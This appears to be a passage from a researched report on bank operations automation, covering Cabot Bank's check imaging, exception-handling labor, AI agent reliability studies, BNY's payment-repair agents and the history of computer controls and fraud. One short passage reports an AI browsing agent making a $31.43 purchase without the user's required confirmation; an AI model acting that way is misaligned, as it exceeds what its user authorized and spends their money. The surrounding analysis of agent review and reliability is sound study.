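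Other banks had the same difficulty. ATD's *The Link to Bottomline Results* describes what happened to a letter that a Wells Fargo cardholder sent in July 1979 after the bank billed him twice. Mailroom clerks on one floor sorted it, a mail clerk on the next floor sorted it again, and another clerk filed it by type of problem in a backlog, where it sat for many days before anyone read it.

Cabot's managers asked the exceptions clerks what irritated them and what would make their jobs better. The clerks wanted to divide the work by customer account, so one person would handle every exception on an account. The managers accepted the idea. The vice-president in charge had been hoping for "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs." Each clerk received 80 hours of training.

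The bank planned this change with imaging in mind but began it while the clerks were still using paper. Before the reorganization, 650 people handled 65,000 exceptions a day. By the end of 1995, after the reorganization but before imaging reached the department, 530 people did the same work, a drop that surprised the managers. A year after imaging arrived, the department needed 470 people for this work.

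### Why one department split jobs and the other combined them

Moving paper checks from one desk to another took time. Autor and colleagues suspect that this is why proof-machine operators had so many tasks, since dividing the work would have meant carrying each bundle of checks between several people. Once the bank could send images of checks anywhere instantly, it could give each task to a specialist and pay less for the tasks that almost anyone could do.

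The easier movement of information also helped the exceptions clerks, but in a different way. Overdrafts and stop-payment orders on one account affect each other, so a clerk who knows about one can anticipate the other. With images, one clerk could see every relevant check without a search. Imaging did not force banks to combine these tasks, however. According to a Cabot manager, some other banks had installed imaging and kept their exceptions clerks specialized.

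Levy and Murnane disagree a little about how free managers are to choose. Their paper stresses managers' discretion, at least in the short run. When The American Prospect interviewed them later, Levy thought the nature of the work would usually determine which tasks computers took over. Murnane added that a design with better jobs would survive only if it also raised productivity.

### Where the two-thirds and one-third come from

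Reorganization removed 120 of the 180 jobs and imaging removed 60, which gives the study's split of two-thirds and one-third. The four possible combinations of job design and technology show what this calculation leaves out:

| Staff per 65,000 exceptions | Paper checks | Check images |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks specialize by problem | 650 | not observed |
| One clerk handles the account | 530 | 470 |

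The empty cell matters because the split of job cuts between imaging and the reorganization depends on which came first. Specialized clerks searched for the same check two or three times, and about 30 of the 650 staff did nothing but carry checks between them. Imaging could have removed much of that work on its own. Had it come first, it might have cut more than 60 jobs and left fewer than 120 for the reorganization to cut.

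The reorganization's share of the gain depends slightly on the measure. Output rose from 100 exceptions per worker to 123 after the reorganization and 138 after imaging. By that measure, the reorganization accounts for 59 percent of the gain instead of 67 percent.

Imaging may also deserve some credit for the first 120 jobs. When the researchers asked why the bank had not reorganized in the late 1980s, when check volume was already rising, managers said they had been busy absorbing the banks it had bought. Autor and colleagues think the case for reorganizing may have become compelling only when managers expected imaging to add to the savings. If so, imaging prompted the reorganization that saved the labor.

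Evidence from one bank can't settle these questions. Cabot had no comparison group, so the figures would also reflect anything else that changed in those years, such as an easier mix of exceptions. The favorable numbers came from managers who had sponsored the reorganization. Cabot was also one of the first banks to reorganize this way and had a vice-president who wanted the change to work, so other banks might have gained less.

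Counting jobs also overstates how much money Cabot saved. Average pay for exceptions clerks rose from $10.64 an hour to $13.50, in 1998 dollars, because they now did more skilled work that competing banks would also pay for. Multiplying staff by pay gives a wage bill of about $6,900 an hour before the changes and $6,300 afterward, a fall of about 8 percent, while staff fell 28 percent. The true saving was probably larger, because the $10.64 leaves out the fifth of the staff in more responsible jobs, who presumably earned more. In deposit processing, which had a smaller cut in staff, the same calculation gives a fall of 11 to 19 percent, depending on the keyers' bonuses, so its wage bill may have fallen by a larger proportion.

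The bank needed no layoffs in exceptions processing either. Turnover was 30 percent a year, so a department that stopped hiring would shrink by 28 percent in about eleven months. But people with only a high school education had held nearly all of the 180 jobs, and managers said their new hiring process favored college graduates.

### Users' own invention and the J-curve

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein gave a general explanation for cases like these in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996). The seller of a computer invents only part of what makes it useful. Each buyer has to invent the rest, including the new jobs, procedures and software that suit its business. They called the buyer's part co-invention. Computers get cheaper every year, but co-invention mostly takes the time of people who understand the business, which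 doesn't get cheaper in the same way. They studied organizations deciding whether to replace mainframes with networks of smaller machines, and found that those with the most complicated uses tended to move slowly because they had the most to reinvent.

EDP Analyzer describes an Australian case in which the wrong people were designing the systems. The Public Service Board of New South Wales provided computing for the state government, and the departments did not much like the systems its specialists designed. In 1973 the board made each department responsible for its own systems. Reviewers then examined all the existing systems and recommended taking about 12 off the computer. The board removed six, and the departments improved the others to save them.

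*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how this investment affects productivity figures. Suppose a department of 100 people processes 12 million items a year, or 120,000 per person. The bank buys a new system and adds ten people for a year to redesign the work and train everyone, so output per person falls 9 percent to 109,000. The next year 60 people can do all the work, and output per person rises to 200,000. On a graph, the line dips and then rises well above its starting point, like the letter J.

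Some of the dip comes from how productivity is measured. In the first year, the ten extra people produced a better way of working, but the statistics count their hours and not what they produced, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later it is too high, because the department benefits from the new way of working, an asset that the statistics don't count as an input.

At Cabot the dip must have been short. Training 530 clerks for 80 hours each took 42,400 hours, and having 120 fewer people in the department saved 4,800 hours in a 40-hour week, so the bank recovered the training time in about nine weeks. This leaves out the managers' planning time, the meetings with clerks and the slower work while people learned their new jobs. Even if these took several times as many hours as the training, the bank would have recovered the time within a year. First National City Bank's trouble in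 September 1971 suggests that a rushed change can take more labor, although nobody seems to have published how much it took there.

Supporters of an investment that has not paid off can also use the J-curve as an excuse, because they can always say that the company is still in the dip. To test this claim, a forecaster should ask for evidence of the investment itself, such as hours spent on training and redesign, and for a date by which productivity should exceed its old level.

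### Whether firms that redesign work gain more from AI

The best-designed studies concern AI assistants, which give a worker suggestions or drafts, and they offer some evidence on both sides. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied more than 5,000 customer-support employees who got an assistant that suggested replies. They resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, although the company had not redesigned their jobs. But each employee already handled a customer's whole problem, as Cabot's clerks did after their reorganization, so few handoffs were left to remove. Imaging raised output per clerk by a similar 13 percent after Cabot had reorganized.

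*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment on work that depends more on other people. Half of about 7,000 office workers received an AI tool inside their usual software for email, documents and meetings. Regular users spent nearly a third less time on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. The researchers attributed this to people changing what they could on their own, but not what required coordination. A bank that gives every clerk an assistant but still passes work between departments in the old way seems most likely to see the same result.

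The evidence that redesigning work raises profit comes mostly from surveys. *The State of AI* (2025), by the consulting firm McKinsey, tested 25 management practices and found that redesigning workflows had the strongest link to higher reported operating profit from generative AI. Only 21 percent of respondents whose companies used the technology said their companies had fundamentally redesigned any workflows. In the firm's second survey that year, *The State of AI in 2025*, about 6 percent of companies were high performers, and they were nearly three times as likely as the others to have redesigned workflows.

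These results fit the Cabot study, but they are much weaker evidence than the size of the surveys suggests. The same person reported both the redesign and the profit, and someone who has just led a redesign has a motive to believe it worked. Well-managed companies may also redesign more workflows and earn more from any technology. McKinsey has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells advice on redesigning workflows.

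Data from the U.S. Census Bureau avoid some of these problems, though they concern factories and an earlier kind of AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues, used the bureau's surveys for 2017 and 2021. It found that AI use lowered productivity and profitability in the short run, while earlier adopters that survived grew more strongly over time, as the J-curve predicts. Older businesses had the largest losses. Among older factories, about a third of the loss came from abandoning structured management practices, so a firm can also reorganize in ways that make it less productive.

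No one seems to have published a comparison like Cabot's for agents in bank operations. BNY has largely fitted its "digital employees" into its existing organization. Scotiabank's agent takes a reconciliation report from raw data to finished document, which is closer to giving one clerk the whole account. Neither bank has reported staff per item before and after introducing agents, so outsiders can't tell which approach saves more labor.

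Agents may make the second approach more attractive. Cabot's clerks needed two weeks of training before they could handle every kind of exception, and higher pay afterward. An agent that can already read all the records needs neither, so combining tasks may be cheaper today than it was in 1995. But the bank still has to decide how to handle each kind of case, give the agent access to several systems and test the combined process. Some handoffs will also remain because of rules that require different people to enter and approve a payment.

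Turner's other criticism, from 1985, was that researchers usually described what office workers did and then projected what a technology would save on those tasks, which assumed that the organization of the work would stay the same. A forecast about agents has the same weakness if it is built from a list of today's back-office tasks. At Cabot, this method would have captured the time imaging could save in finding checks but missed the gain from having one clerk look for them instead of three.

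A bank could do better by testing the four combinations in separate teams: the old process and a redesigned one, each with and without agents. Managers will be most tempted to leave out the team with a redesigned process and no agents, because it costs money and demonstrates nothing new about AI. Without that team, a bank that redesigns the process and adds agents at the same time is likely to credit the agents with the entire saving. At Cabot, the same mistake would have meant crediting imaging with all 180 job reductions, although 120 of them came before imaging reached the department.

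## Errors and exceptions

In 1998, even after imaging and the reorganization, roughly 2 percent of the checks at Cabot Bank took 76 percent of the labor in the deposit and exceptions departments.

### How much labor an exception took

An automated process can fail on an item by stopping it and passing it to a person, or by letting it through with a mistake that somebody has to correct later. Both kinds of failure take labor, so unit labor time has three parts:

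unit labor time = routine handling + (share rejected × time per exception) + (share wrongly accepted × time to correct)

The staffing figures from Autor and colleagues are enough to estimate the first two parts. The calculations below are not in their paper, and the times assume that everyone worked an eight-hour shift.

| | Deposit processing | Exceptions processing |
|---|---|---|
| Items a day | 2,800,000 | 65,000 |
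| Staff | 148 | 470 |
| Labor per item | 1.5 seconds | 208 seconds |
| Share of combined staff | 24% | 76% |

An exception took roughly 140 times as much labor as an ordinary check. Averaged over all checks, exceptions added 4.8 seconds per check to the 1.5 seconds of routine handling. Removing all the routine labor would have cut the two departments' combined staff by only 24 percent, while halving the number of exceptions would have cut it by 38 percent.

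The routine work's share may have been even lower than 24 percent. Autor and colleagues put the share of checks needing individual attention at about 3 percent, which would be 84,000 a day instead of 65,000. At the same labor per exception, the bank would have needed 607 people to handle them, and the routine work would have been 20 percent of the total. The third part of the formula is missing because the study has no count of mistakes that got through or of the time that branches and other staff spent correcting them.

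Even in deposit processing, only the check preparers, about 45 of the 148 staff, did work that every check needed. The rest keyed amounts the software could not read or traced deposits that did not balance. If their work counts as exception handling, about 573 of the 618 people in the two departments, or 93 percent, worked on items the routine process had failed to handle.

### Rejecting a good check or accepting a wrong one

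Before imaging, a person had to key the amount of every check. *Technology and Its Impact on Labor in Four Industries* (Belitsky, Lyon and colleagues, 1986), a BLS study, called proofing and encoding the most labor-intensive parts of check handling. An operator typically handled 1,300 to 2,000 checks an hour, or two to three seconds each, while the fastest sorters handled up to 100,000 an hour. The BLS expected no significant improvement in this equipment over the next few years.

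The software that read 57 percent of Cabot's check amounts sometimes misread an amount and sometimes rejected a check as illegible although it had read the amount correctly. Misreadings cost more because an employee or customer had to notice the mistake and someone then had to trace and correct it. The bank therefore tuned the software to minimize the total cost of processing.

Counting only labor, the bank should accept a reading when:

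chance that the reading is wrong × time to correct it < time to key the amount

Cabot's staffing implies that a keyer spent about one second on each amount that the software could not read. If correcting a misread amount took five minutes, the bank should accept a reading only when the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 300, so even a reading that is 99 percent likely to be right should go to a keyer.

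The 57 percent was therefore partly a choice. With a looser setting, the software would have read more checks but made more mistakes. If the bank had raised the share of checks read by software to 67 percent, and 1 percent of the additional readings had been wrong, it would have saved about 28 hours of keying per million checks and added about 83 hours of corrections.

A bank that gives work to an AI agent has the same choice. If its agent completes 80 percent of cases without help, the agent may be very accurate, or the bank may be letting more wrong answers through. The amount of labor spent on corrections would help distinguish the two, but banks rarely report it.

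### How banks caught errors in the magnetic-ink years

Banks relied heavily on batch totals to find keying mistakes. When a total was off, a reconciler had at most 150 checks to search. But a total can't reveal two mistakes that cancel out, or the right amount posted to the wrong account. The check digit in the account number caught many wrong account numbers. According to SRI, the magnetic reader could also detect a second check through the first, so the machine rejected two checks stapled together.

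Checks that the machine could not read had a separate route. A 1989 patent application, *MICR rejects analysis and management information system*, describes it in detail:

1. The sorter gives every check a sequence number, photographs it on microfilm and drops any check it cannot read into a reject pocket.
2. An operator runs the rejected checks through again at a lower speed, and the machine reads some of them this time.
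3. Repair staff examine the rest and work out the missing characters.
4. They attach a strip with a new magnetic line to the check and send it through again. The sequence number allows the computer to match the corrected check with the failed reading.

The patent attributes the rejects to poor paper, uneven ink, stray ink and bad printing. It estimates that they make up about 1.5 percent of items at a large bank, so a bank processing a million items a day had 15,000 to repair by hand. The inventors had a reason to choose a high figure because they were offering a system for reducing rejects.

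A much earlier survey makes 1.5 percent look plausible. In April 1967, 2 percent of the checks reaching the Federal Reserve lacked the bank's routing number in magnetic ink, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (1967). The share ranged from about 0.6 percent in the Boston district to 6.4 percent in the St. Louis district. The survey covers only one cause of rejects, so its figures are not directly comparable with the patent's.

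The Federal Reserve processed fully encoded checks at 60,000 an hour and nonconforming checks, on slower equipment, at about 1,500 an hour. At those speeds, the 2 percent of checks without a routing number would have taken 45 percent of the processing time. In the St. Louis district, where 6.4 percent lacked one, they would have taken 73 percent.

In American Banker's *Paper-Check Reject System Needs Repair*, a First Union executive named Swords wrote that a reject cost his bank ten times as much to process as a check the machine could read. If 1.5 percent of checks were rejects, they would account for about 13 percent of the processing cost. Cabot's exceptions took a much larger share of labor. Handling a reject usually meant reading a number and typing it again, whereas an overdraft required a decision about a customer.

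Swords also described how one bank's savings could raise another's costs. When the Federal Reserve repaired a rejected check, it often restored only the routing number and the amount, all it needed to collect the money. The check then reached the paying bank without a readable account number, so the machine there rejected it again and a second person had to repair it. Swords was arguing for a change in the Federal Reserve's rules that would save his own bank money, but the second repair follows directly from the procedure.

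**Machines sent some correctly read checks to the wrong bank.** The St. Louis Fed called the "scratched" check the largest "headache" for the computer. A customer would take a check from one bank, cross out its name and write in another's. The machine read the first bank's magnetic number and sent the check there. It didn't reject the check, and the batch still balanced because the amount was right. Someone at the first bank had to notice the handwriting and send the check on.

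Most mistakes of this kind came from what customers wrote, and the reader rarely got a number wrong. The Computer History Museum's *ERMA can do it* puts ERMA's error rate on the order of 1 per 100,000 checks. The patent's reject rate is about 1,500 times as high. The two figures come from different machines and decades, but the gap is large enough to suggest that when magnetic reading failed, the machine nearly always rejected the check instead of misreading it.

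Banks also reduced rejects by changing what customers and other banks sent them. From September 1967, the Federal Reserve no longer handled checks without magnetic routing numbers as ordinary checks, so the banks that sent them waited longer for their money. In the months before, the St. Louis Fed put warning labels on such checks and placards in banks and shops. In the 1970s the Federal Reserve also delayed credit by a business day for deposits of checks that a bank's computers had rejected. The patented system printed letters to customers whose checks often failed and could warn them of penalties.

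General Electric redesigned the ERMA computer to deal with exceptions sooner. The original took checks in any order, so it had to keep the balances of all 50,000 accounts ready at once. According to the account reproduced by SMECC, General Electric's version first sorted the checks into ten groups and kept only a tenth of the balances in memory at a time. Before processing the good checks, it found every check that the bank might have to return. The new design needed nearly 90 percent less memory, and its two computers together were far less complex than the original one.

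### How predictably AI agents fail

When a sorting machine couldn't read a check, it put the check in a separate pocket, where someone was bound to find it. An AI agent that can't work out an answer may instead produce one that looks right, so a bank needs to know more than the agent's success rate.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 14 models on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. Besides accuracy, they measured four other properties. Applied to an agent that repairs payments, these are:

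- **Consistency:** whether the agent gives the same result when it repairs the same payment several times.
- **Robustness:** whether it still works when a tool fails, a date changes format or someone words the instruction differently.
- **Predictability:** whether its confidence is lower on the repairs that it gets wrong.
- **Safety:** how much harm its mistakes do.

Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of model releases, but reliability improved only modestly. The researchers said consistency and predictability need the most urgent work. Those two properties also determine how much checking a bank has to do.

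Their measure of consistent outcomes is worth a closer look:

consistency = average over all tasks of [1 − variance of the results ÷ p(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent gets the same result every time and about 0 if the results are mixed, so the average is roughly the share of tasks on which the agent always succeeded or always failed. 4o4 AI's *New paper*, a secondhand summary, gives scores between 30 and 75 percent. Even at 75 percent, the agents would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on about a quarter of the tasks.

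Suppose two agents each get 10 percent of cases wrong. One always fails on addresses in a particular country, so the bank can send those cases to a person and leave the rest to the agent. The other fails at random, so a reviewer has to check every case, which is far more work.

An inconsistent agent's mistakes are easier to catch in one way, because the bank can run each case twice and send any disagreements to a person. If the agent is wrong 5 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, both answers will be wrong in 0.25 percent of cases. Banks once used a similar check, having separate clerks post the ledger and the customer's statement. But if the agent misunderstands an address the same way each time, the two answers will agree and the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

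The researchers measured predictability partly by how often an agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong. A score of 100 percent means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 50 percent is no better than chance. A bank that wants to tune an agent as Cabot tuned its software needs a score well above 50 percent, because it has to know which answers to send to a person.

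The benchmark results may not apply to banks. The tasks were not bank operations, and newer models have come out since February 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The tests also covered ordinary variation and faults, but not deliberate attacks, which a bank would have to expect. Reliability measured in actual use would be better evidence, but no bank seems to have published how often its agents are wrong or how long people spend reviewing the agents' work.

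Some failures have happened outside the laboratory. Rabanser and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought some for $31.43 without asking him, although OpenAI had designed it to get the user's confirmation before a purchase. For a bank, an unauthorized payment would be the most expensive kind of wrongly accepted item.

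### Payment repair at BNY

BNY offers the most detailed account of agents working on exceptions in a bank. Its payments staff had to intervene manually thousands of times a day to fix problems such as missing country codes, malformed addresses and garbled routing details, according to a Microsoft article about the bank. BNY had already tried ordinary automation, but programmers had to script every step on every screen. Maintaining the scripts took so much effort that staff were "effectively doing two jobs instead of one," said Rachel Lewis, who runs payment operations.

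In 2025 Lewis's team and the bank's engineers built a "digital employee" for one kind of repair. It reads the address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to work out, for example, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and sends the corrected payment to a person for review. BNY kept the task narrow so that staff could trust and audit the results.

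Lewis said that payment checks now take under 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes, and that open investigations fell by nearly 80 percent. Both figures come from BNY through Microsoft, which supplies the bank with cloud computing and AI tools. BNY's chief executive also sits on OpenAI's board (Axios, *AI in the C-suite*, 2026). So the bank and its supplier both have reasons to present the project favorably.

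The 30 seconds may be the time until a payment clears, the agent's own running time or the labor that remains. If a reviewer then spends two minutes on each payment, the labor saving is about 64 percent, not the 91 percent or more implied by the 30 seconds.

The fall in open investigations is also hard to interpret, because the number open depends on how long each one lasts:

open cases = new cases per day × days each case stays open

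If 1,000 cases arrive every day and each stays open for five days, 5,000 are open at any time. If the bank starts resolving each case in one day, the number of open cases falls 80 percent to 1,000. The same number of payments may still be going wrong. Customers benefit from the faster resolution, but the drop in open cases does not measure how many staff hours the bank saved.

Reviewers at BNY also sent back some of the agent's responses. The bank said that the responses were not wrong and that reviewers still had habits from the old way of working. The team responded with what it called coaching, recalibration and retraining. An outsider cannot tell how many of the rejected responses were right, but BNY could find out by having someone who did not know the reviewers' decisions check a sample against the original payment instructions.

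The number of digital employees at BNY has grown slowly. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported more than 100 in October, with payment repair among their tasks. Picker and Shah (2026), in *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*, reported 134 in February, and American Banker's *BNY CEO says AI is a jobs creator, not a destroyer* gave about 140 at the end of March. The count is a poor measure of how much work they do, since one may handle a few cases a day or many thousands.

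BNY's human staff fell from about 53,400 in 2023 to 48,100 by early 2026, according to Picker and Shah. They reported that people had done some of the digital employees' jobs a year earlier, although the bank told Axios in 2025 that AI would not affect headcount. The decline covers the whole bank and is measured from 2023, before the payments agent existed, so it can't be used to estimate what that agent saved.

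### Why exceptions may be a better use of agents than of ERMA

Autor and colleagues explained that earlier computers left exceptions to people because they needed a complete set of if-then instructions, and a case the programmer had not anticipated usually reached a dead end. BNY's scripts had the same weakness. A language model can often interpret a badly written address without a rule for it, so banks can now use software for exceptions, which took most of the labor at Cabot.

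If an agent had resolved half of Cabot's exceptions, and a clerk had spent 60 seconds reviewing each one instead of 208 seconds handling it, the department would have needed about 167 fewer people. That is more than the 148 who did all of the bank's deposit processing. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the agent would probably resolve the easiest half and leave the slower cases to the clerks.

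Agents can also read material that earlier character recognition could not. BNY processes more than 500,000 check images a day in a service that collects payments for its clients, and Microsoft's software reads handwriting and scanned attachments. BNY has not said what share of amounts is read, so we can't compare it with Cabot's 57 percent. Some staff who used to repair payments now look for patterns in clients' mistakes and show clients how their data compares with others'. If clients then send better data, fewer payments will need repair, as happened when banks changed the checks themselves.

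But an agent's errors are often more like the scratched check than the unreadable one. If the agent chooses the wrong York, the payment still has a real city and a valid country code, so it will pass an automatic format check. A reviewer may approve it too, because it looks complete and tidy. To verify the address, the reviewer has to return to the original instruction and look it up again, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

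### When review cancels the saving

Suppose a payment repair takes a person six minutes on average. Nine in ten repairs are ordinary and take 5 minutes 20 seconds each, and the tenth is difficult and takes 12 minutes. One repair in 200 leaves a mistake that takes two hours to correct.

The bank then introduces an agent that completes the ordinary repairs and passes the difficult ones to a person. Before review, 6 percent of all repairs contain a mistake. If staff spend one minute reviewing each completed repair, they catch two-thirds of these mistakes, leaving mistakes in 2 percent of repairs. If they do a full review, they look everything up again, which takes as long as an ordinary repair did before and leaves mistakes in 0.5 percent. All of these numbers are invented except the six minutes, which is close to BNY's figure.

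| Minutes of labor per repair | By hand | Agent, one-minute review | Agent, full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing or reviewing ordinary cases | 4.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Handling difficult cases | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Correcting mistakes that got through | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 6.6 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

With full review, the bank saves no labor, even if the agent finishes its part in seconds. The one-minute review saves 32 percent, but more than half of the remaining labor goes to corrections. That saving would disappear if 3.75 percent of repairs got through with a mistake instead of 2 percent. The table also leaves out the money a bank can lose when a payment goes to the wrong place, which may matter more than two hours of an employee's time.

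The bank could do better by fully reviewing only the cases where the agent is least sure. Suppose it reviews a third of the completed repairs, and these contain nearly all the mistakes, so that only 0.5 percent of repairs still have an uncaught mistake. Labor falls to 3.4 minutes per repair, a saving of 48 percent. But if the agent's confidence has no relation to whether it is right, reviewing a third of the repairs catches only a third of the mistakes. Uncaught mistakes then remain in 4 percent of repairs, and labor rises to 7.6 minutes per repair, more than doing the repairs by hand.

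## Control work that automation created

Staff who review an agent's payment repairs are part of a bank's control function, the people and procedures that prevent, detect and correct errors and fraud. Banks had to rebuild this function once before, because the bookkeepers they stopped needing in the 1960s had also been checking one another's work.

### The checks that disappeared with the clerks

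In a manual bank, several clerks handled each entry, so if a bookkeeper falsified one, the others might notice. *Criminals con the computer* (Porter, 1974) described how a computer center weakened this protection. A few programs did what many clerks had done in stages. Records moved to magnetic tape and discs, which nobody could read without the machine, and offices kept fewer detailed listings. Programs also ran the tests that caught unreasonable entries, so a programmer could make a test skip particular transactions.

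The first federal prosecution for a computer crime involved an automated overdraft report. In 1966 a 21-year-old programmer overdrew his bank account by $1,300 over three months, and the report never listed him because he had altered the program that produced it. The bank found out only when its computer broke down and staff did the calculations by hand. It had no control requiring a second person to review changes to the program.

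### Controls for a computer center

Accountants worked out most of the replacements early. The accounting firm behind Haskins & Sells' *Internal Control in Electronic Accounting Systems* (1965) told its auditors to study a client's computer controls before relying on them. Davis (1968), in *Auditing & EDP*, covered controls inside programs, backup and ways to reconstruct lost records. The main controls, and the gap each one leaves, are:

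| Control | What staff do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate duties | Programmers may not run live accounts, and operators may not change programs | Two people working together |
| Input and output totals | Control clerks compare the total that went in with the total that came out | Mistakes that leave the total unchanged |
| Reconciliation | Staff compare the bank's records with an independent record, such as another bank's statement | Errors common to both records |
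| Access limits | Managers restrict who may enter the computer room or open a file | Misuse by people who need access |
| Backup | Operators store copies of tapes elsewhere and practice rebuilding balances from them | A fault in the program itself |
| Program audit | Auditors run test transactions with known answers and compare the program in use with the approved version | Cases the auditors did not think to test |

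Companies often neglected the last of these. Porter complained that many computer centers did little or no auditing of their data files or of the controls inside their programs. Checking a sample of accounts is a poor substitute. Suppose someone has altered a program to handle one of 50,000 accounts dishonestly. An auditor who checks 100 accounts at random has a 0.2 percent chance of finding it, and one who checks 5,000 has only a 10 percent chance. Comparing the program with its approved version would expose the change at once.

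The U.S. General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs, wanted auditors involved even earlier. A GAO standard required them to review new data-processing systems during design, as a normal part of an audit, though GAO conceded that this would not always be feasible. A record of who changed what is much easier to add before a system is running.

Small banks had particular trouble separating duties. *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974), a BLS study of 136 computer users in many industries, found that the EDP manager at some small sites also programmed and designed the systems. Managers were 17.6 percent of the computer staff at small sites and 7.2 percent at large ones. A bank with three computer employees cannot easily keep them from knowing one another's jobs, so part of the cost of control did not fall with bank size.

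### Union Dime, Equity Funding and Bank of New York

In March 1973 New York prosecutors charged Roswell Steffen, chief teller at a branch of Union Dime Savings Bank, with stealing more than $1.5 million over three years. The press treated it as a computer crime, and Porter wrote that Steffen had moved "electronic money" between accounts. Creative Collaboration's *The supposed first cybercrime may have been a myth* (2023) reports that Ronald Goldstock, a former prosecutor who worked on the case, doubts that Steffen ever touched a computer.

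Neither version is very reliable. Goldstock was recalling events from fifty years earlier. Steffen, who described in a 1974 magazine article how he had used a computer override, was by then selling his expertise as a consultant. The bank's officials had a reason to blame a machine few people understood, and they changed their account during the year. But the missing control is much the same in both versions. One man could take cash and also correct the cash records, and nobody independent checked the corrections. Goldstock also remembers that opening the vault should have taken two people, one with the key and one with the combination, but that a colleague had given Steffen the combination.

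Steffen earned $11,000 a year, and by Goldstock's account he was stealing upwards of $30,000 a day toward the end to bet on races and basketball games. The bank's own checks missed the thefts. They came to light when investigators running an undercover bookmaking operation noticed a gambler who kept losing but never seemed to run out of cash. Donn Parker of SRI, who collected computer crime cases, concluded that nearly all of them were also discovered by chance.

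Equity Funding, an insurance company, collapsed in scandal the same year. Its managers had used the computers to create false insurance policies and make the business look healthier than it was. A dismissed employee exposed them by contacting an expert in insurance stocks. In 1974, Porter could not give an exact loss but put it in the millions. Separating programmers from operators gives little protection when their superiors are directing the fraud. The missing control was an auditor who checked independently that the policyholders existed.

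The period's figures on average losses need some care:

| Source of cases | Computer-related | Other embezzlement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker's 12 bank cases, 1971 | $1,090,000 | about $109,000 | about 10 |
| SRI study of federal bank data, 1972 | $450,000 | $19,000 | about 24 |

The second row comes from The Christian Science Monitor's *Fraud*, and Porter's statement that computer losses were about ten times as large implies the $109,000. The two sources differ nearly sixfold on ordinary embezzlement, so they must have counted different kinds of cases. One or two enormous thefts can also dominate an average of 12 cases. If thefts were discovered mostly by accident, the largest and longest-running were probably the most likely to be found. Both sources support the narrower conclusion that a single dishonest employee could steal far more than before.

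Bank of New York acted as an intermediary in the securities market, receiving securities from some institutions and delivering them to others for payment. *Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) describes how a software failure on November 21, 1985, left the bank unable to deliver what it had received. No theft was involved, but the bank had to borrow a record $22.6 billion from the New York Fed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank 'Glitch'*, the bank was at one point $30 billion in the red, and officials blamed a flaw in a program.

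The bank's direct loss was mainly interest, which came to a little under $5 million for one night on $22.6 billion at the Federal Reserve's lending rate of 7.5 percent. The software flaw stopped the whole operation, whereas a clerk's mistake usually spoils one entry. The bank seems to have had no test that would have exposed the flaw before the program handled live transactions, and no way to continue the work without the program. Spare computers would not have helped if they ran the same software.

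### Whether controls followed failures

| Date | Rule or institution | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | An accounting firm's guide to computer controls | No federal computer crime case |
| October 1969 | EDP Auditors Association | The $1,300 overdraft case |
| 1974 | Auditing standard on EDP | Union Dime and Equity Funding, 1973 |
| 1977 | Law requiring internal accounting controls | Bribery of foreign officials |
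| November 1978 | Consumer rules on electronic transfer errors | Growth of electronic transfers |
| May 1986 | Federal Reserve policy on very large emergency loans | Bank of New York, November 1985 |

Advice on computer controls existed before the large failures, but most of the obligations came afterward. The auditors' association now called ISACA shows how weak the early effort was. The association began with informal dinners in Los Angeles, and seven people then signed its founding papers. Most of the board resigned in 1971, and ISACA describes the organization as effectively at a standstill until others reconstituted it the next year. It held its first conference in 1973, the year of the Equity Funding scandal.

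In 1974 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued a professional standard, *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control*. Auditors already had a duty to evaluate a client's accounting controls, and the standard applied that duty to computer systems. ERMA had been in use for 15 years by then. The timing suggests that the scandals of 1973 sped up the standard, but the institute had published Davis's book six years earlier, so it would probably have written one anyway.

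The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to keep accurate books and maintain a system of internal accounting controls. Congress passed it mainly to stop companies from bribing foreign officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2016). Although the law was not a response to computer fraud, it made weak controls a legal problem for a company's managers, whatever machine kept the books.

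The *Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (1978) created a steady stream of work for banks. The Federal Reserve's copy has separate sections on error resolution, consumer liability and the bank's own liability. A customer generally has 60 days after a statement to report an error. The bank must investigate within 10 business days, or within 45 days if it credits the disputed money in the meantime. Each complaint became an exception with a legal deadline. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* explains how banks must handle these investigations today, so an agent that mishandles a consumer's transfer also creates a case that somebody has to investigate.

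Bank examiners added their own reviews. From 1962, federal supervisors could examine outside companies that processed records for banks. The 1978 statute that contained the transfer rules also set up a council of supervisors to agree on common examination standards. The council later published a handbook for EDP examinations. Bank staff had to prepare for these visits and correct any problems the examiners found.

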